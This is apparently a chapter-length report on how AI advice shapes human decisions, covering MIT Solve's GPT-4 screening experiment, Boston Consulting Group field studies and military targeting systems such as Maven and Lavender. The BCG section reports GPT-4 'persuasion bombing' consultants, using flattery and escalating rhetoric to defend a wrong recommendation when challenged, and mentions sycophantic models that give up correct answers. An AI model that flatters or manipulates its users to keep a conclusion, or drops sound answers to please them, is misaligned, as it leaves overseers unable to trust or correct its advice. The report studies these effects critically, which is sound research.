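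The experiment compared three conditions: no advice, GPT-4's recommendation alone, and the recommendation with its written reasons. Each screener worked under two of the three, and the conditions, their order and the submissions were assigned at random. Differences in results between the conditions are therefore unlikely to come from differences between the people or the proposals. Even screeners without advice could open an AI-written summary of each submission, so the experiment tests the effect of AI advice, not of AI in general.

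Of the 72 screeners classed as experts, 20 were MIT Solve staff and 52 were its reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 screeners were students or recent graduates, most of them business undergraduates. A timer gave everyone two and a half minutes per submission.

### How the advice changed decisions

Screeners passed 68% of submissions without advice, 62% with a recommendation alone and 57% with a recommendation and written reasons. Overall, screeners who received either kind of advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a submission than those who received none. The table gives the share of decisions in which screeners passed a submission, grouped by GPT-4's recommendation.

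| GPT-4's recommendation | No advice | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 submissions) | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on objective criteria (11) | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on subjective criteria (17) | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

In every row, advice moved screeners towards GPT-4's recommendation. The overall rise in rejections therefore depends on how strict GPT-4 was. It was prompted to reject any submission that did not clearly meet the criterion, and it rejected 58% of submissions, while people without advice rejected 32%. With a lower threshold, GPT-4 would have recommended more submissions, and screeners' tendency to follow it could have raised the pass rate. More rejections were not necessarily bad for MIT Solve, which normally screens out about half of its entries.

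The written reasons made a clear difference only in the last row, where they lowered the pass rate by about 12 more points. A screener can check the application for a prototype, but no single fact settles whether a project deserves a reviewer's time, so a fluent argument against it can more easily persuade. In interviews, screeners said they often gave a project the benefit of the doubt when they had no clear reason to reject it, and GPT-4's text gave them one. But this result comes from only 17 submissions, and another 17 might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

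Screeners agreed with GPT-4 in 54% of decisions when they had not seen its advice, 73% when they saw its recommendation and 75% when they also saw its reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, puts the increase at 19%, apparently meaning percentage points. It found that people followed GPT-4 more when its reasons were persuasive and when its assessments on the five criteria were consistent. Consistency is weak evidence that the assessments are right, because one model wrote them all. A refrigerator firm's board could make the same mistake by treating an AI report's criticisms of the Polish acquisition on cost, timing and management as three separate findings.

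### Experts and non-experts

Lane and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts in the overall effect of the advice. "Expert" meant someone with a connection to MIT Solve, and the researchers did not test anyone's knowledge of health care. The result is less certain for GPT-4's subjective rejections, where reasons mattered most. Given the imprecise estimates, written reasons could have moved non-experts anywhere from slightly less than experts to about 20 points more.

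Expertise did matter in one case. When GPT-4 recommended passing a submission and gave reasons, non-experts became about 16 points more likely to pass it, but experts only 3 points. Knowledge of the field may therefore give some protection, but this experiment provides little evidence that it protects against a persuasive rejection.

### What the mouse clicks show

The researchers recorded mouse clicks for everyone except the MIT Solve staff, covering 1,959 decisions. They report that screeners who engaged more deeply with GPT-4's rejections on objective criteria were more likely to override them, especially when the rejections came with written reasons. It would be encouraging if this meant that people who look more closely catch more of GPT-4's mistakes.

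Their regression supports a weaker claim, that the difference in pass rates between screeners with written reasons and screeners without advice shrank as clicks increased. In general, screeners who clicked more rejected more. Among submissions that GPT-4 rejected on objective criteria, twice as many clicks went with a pass rate about 27 points lower without advice and about 8 points lower with written reasons. Overriding GPT-4 meant passing the submission, so even with reasons, screeners who clicked more did not override more.

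On subjective rejections, the pattern reversed for people who saw only a recommendation. Twice as many clicks was associated with a pass rate about 22 points lower, compared with 7 points lower without advice. These screeners may have been looking for the fault that GPT-4 had not explained. Some may have found a real one, while others may have mistaken a minor weakness for it, much as Recchia's participants became more confident in wrong answers after doing research.

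Clicks are also a poor measure of attention. A person can read a page carefully without clicking, and someone may click more because they were already unsure. Decision times are slightly more informative. They hardly differed between the conditions, although one group had several hundred extra words available. Anyone who read those words presumably spent less time on the submission itself.

### Whether the advice improved the decisions

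The judges rated each submission on four qualities, and the average ratings were between roughly 3.5 and 4. The next table gives the difference in average rating between the submissions that screeners passed and those they rejected. These differences are calculated from the working paper's regressions. A larger difference means screeners were better at picking submissions the judges liked.

| Quality | No advice | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with reasons |
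|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the competition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of advice helped, although the gain on impact with written reasons could be due to chance. The differences between the last two columns are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The working paper's discussion attributes better choices only to the recommendation without reasons, which these figures do not support. The 2025 version reports that people did better with either kind of AI advice than without it, and that adding reasons brought no further improvement.

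The latest version returns to the first conclusion. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its finding that recommendations without reasons improve decision quality, "whereas narrative explanations do not". The benchmark also seems to have changed. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 results, it came from four human experts, and the researchers classed each decision as correct, a false approval or a false rejection. By this measure, written reasons reduced false approvals but substantially increased false rejections.

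If screeners change their standard, different measures of the same decisions could support different conclusions. If reasons prevent ten false approvals but cause ten false rejections, the share of correct decisions stays the same, while the submissions that people pass could have higher average ratings than before. In signal detection theory terms, the screeners would have become stricter without getting better at telling strong submissions from weak ones.

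Every version reports that written reasons made people follow GPT-4 more without improving their decisions beyond what the recommendation alone achieved. The versions differ on whether the reasons also cancelled the recommendation's benefit. This difference matters to an organisation choosing between advice with reasons and no advice, but less to one that already shows recommendations and is considering adding reasons to help its reviewers.

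The working paper's comparison also leaves out GPT-4's own choices. GPT-4 alone may have done better than people with its advice, as AI systems did in many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. If so, MIT Solve would have done better on these ratings by following GPT-4 every time.

### How reasons suppressed productive overrides

GPT-4 rejected some submissions that the experts rated highly. A screener who passed one of these made a productive override. Co-author Charles Ayoubi said in a podcast interview, ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, that screeners overrode such mistakes 80% of the time when they saw only GPT-4's recommendation, but 40% when they also saw its reasons.

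Suppose GPT-4 wrongly rejects ten good submissions. At these rates, a screener who sees only its recommendations would still accept eight of them and lose two. A screener who also reads its reasons would lose six, three times as many.

This effect is much larger than the 12-point difference for all subjective rejections, so it must come from a small number of submissions. If reasons made no difference to the others, a 40-point drop on about five of the 17 would produce the 12-point average. The direction of the effect fits the rest of the evidence, but there are too few submissions to show that reasons would halve productive overrides elsewhere.

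According to the passage Wright quotes from the 2026 version, GPT-4's reasons work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A screener who sees only "reject" has to open the application to find out why, but one who also gets a coherent explanation may feel that this work is done. Lane and colleagues call the reasons a narrative because they are plausible text that need not reveal how the model reached its recommendation. Screeners therefore can't tell whether a recommendation is right from how well it is argued.

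This does not explain why reasons had more effect on rejections than on approvals. Okoone reports that the researchers point to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting a project also commits no money and changes nothing, so it can feel safer. And people may be quick to reject unusual ideas even without AI advice. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes research in which people who openly endorsed creativity still associated novelty with impracticality. Lane and colleagues' 2025 version found some evidence that written reasons increase the rejection of unconventional projects with high potential, which are the projects a firm most needs to keep if it wants an AI system to widen its choices.

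### An error that later checks never see

MIT Solve sends submissions that pass the first screening to outside judges, who choose finalists. The finalists then present their projects to a panel that picks the winners. This leaves two more chances to reject a weak project that passed the first screening, but a strong project that failed it is not reviewed again.

The organisation also has no record of its false rejections. It can estimate false approvals by counting the projects that passed screening and then got poor marks from the judges, but rejected projects never get marks. *Innovating with Generative AI* therefore describes the failures of screening as "by construction, invisible". In the experiment, they became visible only because experts also assessed the projects that screeners had rejected.

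An organisation that tunes its AI system on past decisions can repeat the mistakes in them. The researchers gave GPT-4 examples from MIT Solve's previous screening. If earlier screeners had wrongly rejected a certain kind of project, these examples could teach the model to reject it too, and the model's written reasons would give the next screeners an argument for doing the same. An organisation could check for this by sending a random sample of rejected projects to the later judges without telling them which ones had been rejected.

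A second screener offers some protection against wrong rejections by the AI. In MIT Solve's usual process, two people read each submission independently and discuss it only if they disagree. If their errors were independent, then at the rates Ayoubi gave, both would follow a wrong rejection 4% of the time (0.2²) when they saw only the recommendation and 36% of the time (0.6²) when they also saw the reasons. The true figures are probably higher, because both people read the same advice.

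For the same reason, an AI recommendation is not quite the second opinion that Ayoubi suggests treating it as. A colleague may know something about a clinic in Bangladesh that the application leaves out, whereas GPT-4 had little to go on except the application the screener was reading. Similarly, *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports that MIT researchers found people's decisions can get worse when they mistake repeated evidence for an independent opinion.

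A false acceptance can be a more serious error than a false rejection. Okoone reports that the researchers think written reasons could be useful in fraud detection and quality control, where an organisation may want people to be more cautious. But the organisation should choose this deliberately, because reviewers who read persuasive objections may become stricter without noticing.

### How far the result carries

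The 2026 results are measured against the opinions of a small panel. If each of four experts independently misjudged a quarter of submissions, they would split two against two on about 21% of them, and a majority would be wrong on another 5%. Among 48 submissions, that is about ten ties and two or three wrong verdicts. The experts also judged the projects on paper, and nobody knows which of them would have improved anyone's health. A "false rejection" in this experiment is therefore a disagreement with the panel, which may be mistaken about the unusual projects that are hardest to judge.

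GPT-4 is also old by the standards of late 2026. A newer model would probably reject fewer good projects, but its explanations for wrong rejections might be more persuasive. In the example with ten wrong rejections, screeners who saw only the recommendation lost two good projects. Screeners who always followed a newer model's reasons would do at least as well only if the model made no more than two wrong rejections, a fifth as many as GPT-4. Some current models may be that much better at judging health projects, but this experiment cannot show whether they are.

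Other studies suggest that written reasons have a similar effect outside MIT Solve. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust as the share of wrong answers among those people judged correct. Participants accepted more AI answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation. False trust was very high with one kind of explanation and lowest when participants saw both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in which doctors and laypeople judged medical images. Adding explanations to the AI advice could do more harm than good in some situations. Both studies used tasks with right answers, so they support the finding about persuasion more than the finding about subjective criteria.

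The conditions at MIT Solve gave people little chance to resist the AI's advice. They had two and a half minutes per submission and received a small flat payment or course credit regardless of how well they chose. Unlike chatbot users, they could not question GPT-4 or argue with it. The refrigerator firm's directors have weeks, care about the result and can ask for more evidence. Okoone reports that the researchers recommend testing later stages of decision-making, where people have fewer options and more reason to verify the advice.

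The experiment is therefore a better guide to the early work that directors rarely see. Suppose the refrigerator firm asks its AI system for forty ways to enter a foreign market, then has two analysts cut them to four with the system's comments beside each one. Like the screeners, the analysts would have many proposals, little time and a fluent objection to most of them. Public funders also have to decide how to screen proposals. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) reports that India's Department of Science and Technology has begun exploring AI tools for managing research funding, and that there is little evidence on whether such tools suit early screening.

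Unlike the screeners, the analysts would have no independent account to check the AI's objections against. People outside MIT Solve had devised the 48 projects and written the applications, so a screener who doubted GPT-4's objection could check it against the application. At the refrigerator firm, the same system would have written both the proposal and the objection. If it described the licensing deal carelessly and then rejected it as vague, the analysts would find that the objection matched the proposal.

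## Field studies of consultants and entrepreneurs using AI advice

In 2023, consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy, worked on a business case in which they had to decide which of a company's brands to invest in. This was closer to a real strategic decision than any task in the laboratory experiments. The consultants used GPT-4 in a chat window and could question the model freely, whereas the screeners at MIT Solve could only read its reasons. They also had a stake in the result, because taking part successfully counted towards their annual bonuses.

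### A business case that GPT-4 got wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 early-career BCG consultants. The researchers gave 373 of them a case about Kleding, a fictitious clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. BCG's own report, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), reproduces the question: if the chief executive must pick one brand to invest in to increase revenue, which should it be, and why?

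The consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers tested the case beforehand to make sure that the April 2023 version of GPT-4 would get it wrong on the first attempt. They then randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training course.

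| Group | Chose the right brand | Average time | Coherence score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

On average, access to GPT-4 lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points. Most consultants with GPT-4 still chose the right brand, so they either disregarded its first answer or got it to produce a better one. But among consultants who would have been right on their own, GPT-4 led at least one in six to a wrong answer, and nearly three in ten of those with training.

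These figures do not measure how often AI advice misleads consultants, because the researchers chose a case on which they knew GPT-4 would fail. The figures also do not measure how well consultants can tell good advice from bad, because the case gave consultants no sound advice to wrongly reject.

The last column of the table should worry a board more than the first. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Recommendations for the wrong brand scored about 5.3 without AI and about 7 with GPT-4, while those for the right brand scored only about 6 without AI. A director who judged the reports by how well they were argued would therefore have preferred a typical wrong answer written with GPT-4 to a typical right answer written without it.

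The training lasted about 30 minutes. It warned consultants about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem-solving, showed them an example of its reasoning going wrong and cautioned them against relying on it heavily. The trained consultants did worse than those who had GPT-4 without the training, although the difference is only borderline statistically significant. Candelon and colleagues suspect that the training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The trained consultants also finished about five minutes sooner, so they may simply have spent less time on the interview notes.

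### Good ideas that resemble one another

The other 385 consultants had a task that suited GPT-4. They proposed new shoes for a neglected market or sport, then planned how to launch one of them. With GPT-4 they completed about 12% more of the work, and human graders rated its quality about 32% higher on average.

Candelon and colleagues found that the more a consultant's answer differed from GPT-4's draft, the lower its quality tended to be. Answers that differed by 10% more ranked about 17 percentile points lower. The consultants decided for themselves how much to rewrite, so this does not prove that rewriting lowered the quality. But it suggests that few of them could improve on the draft.

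They also found that ideas from consultants with GPT-4 were 41% less diverse than ideas from those without it, and that editing GPT-4's output added little variety. This is a problem for the option-set check. If five analysts at the refrigerator firm each ask the same model for eight ways to enter a foreign market, the firm will have forty proposals. Each may be better than an analyst would have written alone, but many could be variations on a joint venture. Reviewers who grade the proposals one at a time will not notice the overlap, so somebody has to check the whole list for missing kinds of entry.

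### How GPT-4 replied to challenges

BCG's chat platform recorded every message between the consultants and GPT-4. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used these records to study what happened when consultants working on the clothing brands tried to validate GPT-4's advice. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, they followed 72 such consultants and sorted the persuasive techniques in GPT-4's replies into the three classical categories of rhetoric.

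GPT-4 appealed to credibility (*ethos*) by setting out calculations step by step, apologising for an error while presenting it as minor, or blaming the user for not supplying data. It appealed to logic (*logos*) with, for example, a comparison of the brands using precise figures that favoured the original recommendation. It appealed to emotion (*pathos*) by telling consultants that they were right, repeating their wording and using "we", as if it were their partner in the analysis.

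The researchers describe three stages of escalation, which they call "persuasion bombing". When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 defended it with more statistics and other information. *Validating LLM Output?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, adds that much of this material was unrequested and could overwhelm the user. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4's replies became more emotional. It apologised, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of its effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion. Further questions brought a wider mix of all three kinds of appeal.

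Suppose a director of the refrigerator firm asks whether 14.2% is too high for the Mexican factory. In its first reply, the system might add tables on wages and freight. In its second, it might thank the director for a sharp question, correct a rounding error in one table and lower the figure to 14.1%. The director might conclude from this small correction that the system had reconsidered the estimate, although the main assumption behind it had not changed.

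Accounts of the study differ on its size. Walsh gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, but *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives 244 consultants. Most likely, 244 consultants had GPT-4 for this case and 72 of them tried to validate its answers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues list 119 consultants with GPT-4 alone and 125 who also had training, a total of 244.

The 4,339 prompts probably also come from all 244 consultants, which would be about 18 each, or one every minute and a half at the average time spent on the case. If the 72 had written them all, each would have averaged 60, or one every 28 seconds. If the prompts do come from all 244, about seven in ten consultants with GPT-4 never tried to validate its answers in the chat, although some may have checked them against the spreadsheet or the interview notes.

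Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* counts 132 attempts at validation and reports that GPT-4 responded to every one by escalating. The company sells training on this problem, and Walsh says only that this "often" happened. If the 72 people made 132 attempts in total, at most 30 of them could have tried three or more times. The evidence for the later stages of escalation may therefore come from a fairly small group.

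### Whether the rhetoric caused wrong decisions

The logs are good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote when consultants challenged it, but much weaker evidence that its rhetoric made anyone choose the wrong brand. The researchers did not randomly vary how GPT-4 replied, and consultants decided for themselves whether to challenge it and when to stop. Those who asked a third time were not satisfied with the first two replies, so they may have differed from the rest in knowledge or patience.

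Most of the wrong answers may have come from consultants who never challenged GPT-4. About 85 of the 244 consultants chose the wrong brand. Even if all 72 who tried to validate GPT-4's output were wrong, at least 13 wrong answers would have come from consultants who did not try. If both groups were wrong equally often, those who did not try gave about 60 of the 85. Many participants needed no second or third reply to persuade them. Candelon and colleagues write that many accepted GPT-4's mistaken output at face value, and in informal conversations many said they had found its rationale very convincing.

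The coding also cannot distinguish manipulation from an ordinary defence of an answer. An honest analyst with the right answer would also show the calculations, cite figures and perhaps thank the client for a good question. The replies were harmful here because the conclusion was wrong and stayed wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) draws on a definition of persuasion that requires intent, and chat logs cannot establish that GPT-4 had any. Hila Lifshitz, one of the persuasion study's researchers, says that the logic of such systems "is designed for adoption and stickiness". Testing that explanation would require comparing models with different training.

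The length of an AI's reply may matter as much as its rhetoric. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* notes that asking a model for different persuasive styles also changes how much it writes, and that limiting the length can make it less persuasive. A consultant with half an hour for the case might accept a long reply for lack of time to check it. A one-page limit might help that consultant, but stopping the flattery would not help much.

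Downes (2026), a writer on education and technology, doubts that the case has a single correct answer and points out that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. The control group's results are some evidence that the case does have a correct answer, since 84.5% of consultants without AI chose the expected brand, while guessing among the three brands would have produced it about a third of the time. But BCG consultants wrote the case, worked through it and graded it, so the agreement could partly reflect a shared way of thinking. A board doesn't have a known correct answer for its own decision, and it cannot tell from an adviser's persistence whether the adviser is right.

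### Newer models may give way too easily

Downes also objects that the model dates from 2023, and this is the more serious limit on the findings. Later models may have the opposite fault. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (August 2025) tested how models change position, for better and for worse, over several rounds of persuasion on questions about knowledge and safety. It found a trend towards sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, in the newer models of the time. Models of late 2026 may behave differently again.

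A model that withdraws its answer whenever it is challenged is no more useful as a check than one that never does. Suppose a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, and a reviewer challenges each one without offering new evidence. The next table shows how likely the first answer is to be right when the model keeps it and when the model withdraws it.

| Type of system | Withdraws wrong answers | Withdraws right answers | Chance first answer is right if kept | Chance first answer is right if withdrawn |
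|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 10% | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Compliant | 90% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Discerning | 80% | 10% | 95% | 33% |

The reviewer learns nothing from the first two systems' replies. The compliant system may be the more dangerous one, because a director who dislikes a sound proposal can get the system to withdraw it and then tell the board that even the AI no longer supports it. A reply is informative only if the system withdraws wrong answers more often than right ones.

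The BCG case doesn't show which kind of system GPT-4 was. The task was designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, so the logs contain no challenges to a correct answer. A firm could test its own system by asking it a few dozen questions with known answers, then challenging both its correct and its incorrect responses.

### Entrepreneurs, analysts and investors

Unlike the consultants, who only had to hand in a recommendation, entrepreneurs live with the results of the business advice they take. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Otis and colleagues that randomly gave some small-scale entrepreneurs in Kenya access to AI business advice. Access made no difference on average to how they fared, but the stronger entrepreneurs benefited, while the weaker ones tended to do worse when they followed the AI's suggestions.

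An average effect of zero can hide real harm, because the average is also zero when half of a group gains 10% and the other half loses 10%. A firm that wants to know whether AI advice helps its regional managers would need to measure the effect separately for strong and weak branches.

The consultants designing shoes showed the opposite pattern. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that GPT-4 raised the performance of the weaker half by 31% and that of the stronger half by 11%. The results may differ because all the consultants had the same exercise and GPT-4 wrote good answers to it, so weaker consultants could catch up by copying them. Each Kenyan business was different, and its owner had to judge which suggestions suited it. Stronger businesses may also have had more money and staff to carry out good advice.

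The right choice of foreign market depends on facts about the firm that the AI system may not have, so choosing one is more like running one of those businesses than designing a shoe for a fictitious company. But ability alone is not enough protection. In the Kleding case, even the consultants who had done best on a similar problem without AI did 17% worse with GPT-4.

A later BCG trial, with 573 participants, had a more encouraging result. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants ChatGPT and training for data-science tasks outside their own skills. ChatGPT could not solve the tasks by itself, but consultants with it scored higher than those without it on all three tasks, though not as high as expert data scientists. People can get useful help from a system that would fail alone. These consultants had little to lose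 by using ChatGPT because they did not know how to do the work themselves, whereas most consultants could solve the Kleding case unaided.

Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that using ChatGPT had made these consultants better at answering technical questions without it. A firm may think an analyst who has produced a good market forecast with AI is qualified to do the evidence check on the next one, but the analyst may have learned little about how to find a mistake in it.

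*Can GPT-4 Sway Experts' Investment Decisions?* (Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues, 2025) found that analyses written by GPT-4 affected the investment decisions of both amateurs and professionals. The changed decisions were not necessarily worse, because a good analysis should change some minds. But a firm cannot assume that an experienced finance director will be unaffected by a well-written case for Mexico.

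### Where to check the evidence

Questioning the system that produced an option does not independently check the evidence behind it. When the refrigerator firm's director asks the system about the 14.2% return, every reply may rest on the same old industry survey as the original estimate, in which case ten replies add no more evidence than one.

Every consultant already had the evidence that would have corrected GPT-4 on the Kleding case, in the interview notes. At the refrigerator firm, the equivalent of checking those notes is to open the industry survey itself. The persuasion study also recommends checking facts outside the chat, alongside remedies such as separate AI critics. The firm can make this check more reliable by assigning it to someone who has not taken part in the conversation, and having that person write down a conclusion before reading the system's defence of its estimate.

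Questioning the system is still useful for finding out what to check. Asking "Which document does this figure come from, and on what page?" gives the reviewer something to look up elsewhere, whereas "Are you sure?" tends to prompt reassurance or a retraction. Asking the same question in several ways can also expose contradictions worth investigating, like those some of Recchia's participants noticed.

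Some assumptions cannot be checked against a document. If the Mexican forecast assumes that local competitors will not cut their prices, the system can produce endless arguments for this without any observation of what competitors do. The reviewer could ask a Mexican distributor how those competitors reacted the last time a foreign manufacturer entered the market. If the firm cannot find anyone who knows, the board should see the price assumption marked as a guess, along with the return recalculated for a price war.

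## The record of systems in use, from military targeting to hiring

Choosing a target for an air strike is usually one of many similar choices within an approved plan, and rarely a strategic decision. But targeting offers the largest public record of people approving machine-generated options under pressure, and a strike is irreversible. Armed forces have used targeting software in real wars since 2017, whereas the AI battle plans in the Air Force's DASH exercises were used only in simulation. Much of the targeting record is secret, so outsiders can learn more about how approval works than about how often it fails. Employers who use software to choose staff have better data, because they can see how long each new worker stays.

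### From drone footage to an approved target

Project Maven, a US military programme, began with computer vision, software that recognises objects such as vehicles in images. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Google was its first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System displays data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources together on one screen.

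*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes software that takes in images, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units, and links the records that seem to concern the same thing. It then lists likely threats for an officer in charge of artillery and missiles, ranks them and suggests which unit is best placed to attack each one. The officer approves or refuses. If the officer approves, the software can write the order in the correct format and send it to the unit.

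This is close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer carries out its suggestion once a person agrees. The officer can check a proposed target against the video, but nothing on the list prompts the officer to ask about a threat that the software ranked too low or never detected.

The best-known figure about Maven is that 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003. Other changes over those almost two decades may explain part of the saving, and the comparison measures labour, not accuracy. If the number of targets is the same, staff time per target has fallen by 99%. That is harmless if all the lost time was spent copying coordinates from one system to another. But some of the 2,000 probably noticed mistakes while they handled the files, and the headcount is not evidence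 of how many such mistakes the 20 still catch.

Maven's first trial with the corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. But by 2025 Maven had 20,000 active users, and by early 2026 every US combatant command (the headquarters that direct operations in a region or field) had licences for it.

### The Iran war and the Minab school

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite media reports that Maven was central to the fast pace of targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. They say public statements by US Central Command, which ran the campaign, also suggest that AI tools made this pace possible.

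On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that UN and Iranian officials put the death toll at 168 or more, including over 100 children under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016.

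Livingstone's article connects the school strike with the Pentagon's push for AI targeting, and reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Neither that outsider's opinion nor the evidence that the US used AI in the wider campaign establishes that software proposed the school as a target or misidentified the building.

The history of the site suggests that a reviewer would have needed to check the target against sources other than the target file. If the file, whether compiled by a person or a machine, relied on images older than the wall, it would show the building as part of a naval base. An officer who compared the proposed target with the file would find that the two agreed, and repeating the comparison would not reveal the mistake. A recent satellite image or a list of local schools could. The refrigerator firm's directors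 would have the same problem if they checked the 14.2% return only against the old survey it came from.

### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

The US military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders cannot compare them with strikes that did not. Shabibi's investigation, which the news site The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars published together in November 2026, instead compares two periods in Somalia. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the software reached US special forces there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives the figures in the first three rows of the table, and the last row follows from them.

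| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

More frequent strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19. If deaths per strike had stayed at the earlier level, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

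The higher rate of harm could be due to chance. The rates, one in seven and one in five, correspond to about 9 of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed and the strikes were independent, a gap at least this large would appear more than a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants (The Intercept, 2020). Donald Bolduc, the retired general who then headed US special operations in Africa, said that the burden of proof for choosing targets had "changed dramatically". Bot Mutiny reports that the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private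 contractors.

The "before" period thus includes about fifteen months under the strict rules and nine under the loose ones, while all of the "after" period falls under the loose ones. Civilian deaths would probably have risen between the two periods even without Maven. Monthly figures would be more informative, because a jump in spring 2017 would suggest the rules were the cause, while one at the start of 2018 would be more consistent with an effect of the software. Contractors and other changes could still make the cause hard to identify.

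The counts also have problems. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019. The "after" period straddles this change, so some of the difference could come from how strikes were recorded. The same page estimates at least 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 in only four years, so the new analysis probably includes strikes whose attribution to the US is less certain.

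Maven may still have contributed to the harm. One of its purposes was to find more targets and attack them sooner, so some of the additional strikes may be an effect of the software. In that case, controlling for the number of strikes would hide part of the harm. Manson also reports that Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, although this may not apply to Somalia, where the developers had got their first training footage. Bot Mutiny relays The Intercept's conclusion that the Pentagon's secrecy makes AI's role in civilian harm almost impossible to establish. The Intercept's investigation also found no evidence that AI made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

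In one case it is at least clear where the software entered the decision. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most surveillance was on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men on their way home from work at an olive press and blew off the right arm of a third, known as Barakat. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

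Without the software, the commander might never have had to decide about that vehicle. The detection system correctly found a vehicle that people had overlooked. The mistake was treating it as a threat, which a more accurate detector would not have prevented. Whether the commander's approval was more than nominal depends on what the commander could see of the people inside and how long there was to look, neither of which is public.

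### Lavender and the twenty-second review

Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly proposed individuals as targets. Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. His article later became part of the record of a US congressional hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that a manual check of a sample had found the system wrong about 10% of the time. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

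At 20 seconds each, one person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list would contain 3,700 errors. Confirming that the target is male catches an error only when the system has selected a woman. A male civilian mistaken for a fighter would still pass, so giving the officers five minutes instead of 20 seconds would have helped little unless they also checked more than the target's sex.

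The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and military directives.

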